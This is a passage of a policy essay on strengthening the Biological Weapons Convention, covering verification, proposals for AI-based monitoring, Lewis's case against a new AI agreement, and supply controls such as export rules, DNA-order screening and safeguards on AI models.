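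If inspectors had visited 100 of 5,000 declared sites at random each year (both numbers are invented), a particular site would have had a 2% chance of a visit in any year and about an 18% chance over ten years. The chance of finding anything would have been lower still, and the visits would never have reached a site that the government had not declared. A protocol would therefore probably have worked more by making a cover-up risky than by finding weapons.

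Inspections could also help a weak state that has no weapon, but only if its adversary is willing to believe the result. Meselson argues that inspections can resolve unfounded suspicions, which might have spared the al-Shifa plant in Sudan. In early 2003, however, UN inspectors working in Iraq had found no active weapons programmes when the United States decided to invade.

### The Working Group and AI-based verification

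Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. The group's topics include compliance and verification, scientific advice, transparency and peaceful cooperation. It must report to a review conference in 2027. It works by consensus, so any member can block a result.

The group had a draft of its final report by August 2025 but was still negotiating a year later. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported after the August 2026 session that only five negotiating days remained. Delegations had moved closer to agreement on a body to advise members about new science, but they still disagreed sharply about controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology.

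That dispute goes back to Article X of the treaty, which obliges members to cooperate on peaceful biology and give one another broad access to it. *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that the treaty has no protocol defining this duty, so each state decides for itself what the duty requires. Some states see export restrictions as a breach of Article X, while others defend their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. Poorer members may reasonably ask why they should accept more inspections if they get little access in return.

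In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC and pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi et al., 2025) describes the speech as a sign of growing momentum. It was certainly a change of position for the United States, which had rejected the last serious attempt at verification.

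More than a year later, members still have no such system. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Working Group that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The treaty also has no permanent body to assess new science. The response so far has mostly been research and discussion. In August, UNIDIR (the UN's disarmament research institute) and the office that supports the BWC held two meetings on how science and technology could help the treaty, and participants discussed AI-based monitoring as early research (UNIDIR, 2026).

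AI could plausibly help check a country's declarations against its scientific publications, its purchases and satellite images, a job too large for a few analysts. But it would have to be very accurate. In the earlier example, only about 30% of the laboratories that analysts flagged as suspicious were real cases. For that share to reach 90%, the proportion of innocent laboratories flagged would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

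An AI system would also have little data on a country that publishes and trades as little as North Korea. Other governments would need to trust whoever chose the system's data, and many would not trust an American company. Even an accurate warning would only identify a site worth visiting, and the BWC gives nobody the right to visit it. AI might help target inspections, but states would still have to agree to allow them.

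Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a UNIDIR article from November, argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks. This usefully corrects a debate dominated by pandemics, since past programmes mostly sought weapons for narrower purposes. It also gives negotiators more to do when they have almost no time left.

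### Lewis's case against a new agreement

Calls for a new international agreement on AI and biological weapons grew louder in August 2026, after news of AI-generated viruses intended to attack bacteria. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, called the idea "disconnected from reality".

Lewis argues that an agreement would need the major powers to see the same danger and agree that it required action. He thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis and memories of the Second World War gave American and Soviet leaders that common ground. Today, in his view, China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and China appears to believe it can manage them without slowing development. China might also join talks mainly to hold back the United States. Lewis wants few participants because each additional one makes agreement harder. He would rather ask what could supplement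 existing treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

Lewis explains the politics better than the weapons. He writes that biological weapons are easy to create but hard to use, and that nobody has used them except in two small attacks. This omits Japan's attacks on China. Past programmes also suggest that the weapons have been hard to make. If AI is reducing that difficulty, action is more urgent than he allows.

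The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that states do not always need a shared scare before they agree to a treaty. No biological version of the Cuban Missile Crisis preceded it, and the major powers agreed to it within a few years, largely because the weapons seemed to have little value to them. But they could agree so quickly partly because the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start. A new agreement reached in the same way might be just as easy to break.

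Guterres wants members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) to strengthen it urgently. He and Lewis would both build on the treaty, and they differ mainly about how much governments will accept. The INTENT Framework's interpretation of the BWC supports building on it, because a new ban on AI-designed weapons would mostly repeat the existing one. There is no agreed limit on the AI models and biological tools themselves.

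Smaller steps between the United States and China may be more realistic than a treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no means of enforcement and did not cover biology, but it shows that the two governments can agree on a narrow point despite their rivalry. They could each promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. This would require little change from them if they are obeying the Biological Weapons Convention, but it would also do little to reassure anyone who doubts their compliance.

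An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI models would matter even if no weak state joined, because the two countries produce most of the leading models and their limits would affect what other governments could obtain. But it would not make those governments any safer from attack, and it might look like an attempt by two nuclear powers to keep a weapon from everyone else. Meselson would probably have agreed that this was the aim and defended it.

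### Controls on supply

Supply controls are meant to keep dangerous materials, equipment or knowledge from people who might misuse them. Most were designed to stop individuals and small groups, so they are less effective against a government.

| Control | Purpose | Legal status | Effect on a state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep sensitive organisms and equipment from suspect buyers | Binding under national laws | Can delay it and reveal purchases |
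| Screening of DNA orders | Stop customers without a legitimate reason from buying dangerous sequences | Mixed; much of it is voluntary | Small |
| Safeguards on hosted AI models | Refuse dangerous help and detect misuse | Mostly company policy, with some legal duties | Some, while its scientists use those models |
| Limits on openly released models | Keep dangerous abilities out of public models | Few specific rules | Depends on decisions made before release |

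Export controls are the only item in the table that governments designed largely to stop other governments. The Australia Group, an informal body of more than 40 members, began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members agree on lists of organisms, toxins and equipment that exporters need a licence to sell abroad, and each member enforces the lists through its own laws. China and Russia are not members, but both have their own export controls. The BWC also forbids its members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to keep such weapons from non-state groups and to maintain export controls.

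These rules bind the seller, not the state that wants the weapon, but they can still delay that state. If export controls added a year to the 1.9-year AI-assisted programme in the earlier example, it would take 2.9 years, which might be long enough for a crisis to pass or for foreign intelligence to notice. Controls are less effective for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons because so much of the equipment has ordinary uses, and broader control lists interfere more with medicine in poorer countries.

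Export controls on AI are newer and have a broader aim. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to several countries, mainly to limit military and technological competition. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the most advanced closed models, but not on openly released ones. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. Lewis thinks one country's export controls are no substitute for an agreement, and that technical safeguards also need political consent from all sides.

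Companies that make custom DNA can screen both the sequence and the customer before they fill an order. Many of the large ones have done this voluntarily since 2009. A 2024 American framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His administration's AI plan that July supported a similar requirement with stronger enforcement. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

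Screening DNA orders is a sensible protection against people or small groups with no good reason to order dangerous material. It protects less against governments, because their laboratories have legitimate reasons to study disease and screening does not cover DNA that a state makes for itself. Stopping small groups would still help even where states already had biological weapons, because fewer people could then start an outbreak that others might blame on a state known to have threatened one.

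Companies that offer AI models through their own services safeguard them by training the models to refuse dangerous requests, checking conversations automatically and closing accounts. They may also give vetted scientists more access than the public. Most of these safeguards remain company policy, but the law has begun to require some of them. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons.

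Anthropic's account closures show that these safeguards can already affect government scientists. But they only apply while the scientists use that company's service, and a private firm must then decide which countries' medical researchers to trust. Paxton's Botox example shows how easily the firm could base that decision on politics instead of evidence.

Openly released models have none of this continuing supervision. Anyone can download and run them, which helps scientists who cannot afford commercial services or do not want to depend on a foreign company. The developer cannot recall a model or watch how people use it, so the important decisions come before release. The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, in 2025, and left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. European law exempts many open models from some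 duties, but developers must still assess the most powerful ones for serious risks.

Developers first need to know which tools are dangerous enough to hold back. Participants at the UNIDIR meetings in August considered a RAND scale for rating the risks of AI tools used in biology. Such ratings would let governments restrict a few tools and leave the rest alone, but somebody would have to update the ratings as the tools improve.

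Meselson's argument applies more directly to open release than to any other part of AI policy. A government that funds a specialised biological model and then publishes it pays for the difficult work and gives every other government a copy. The benefit to medicine may easily justify this for most models, but there are a few whose main new ability would be to make a pathogen more dangerous. In those cases, *g* is small and copying costs almost nothing. The United States was in a similar position when it gave up its biological weapons.
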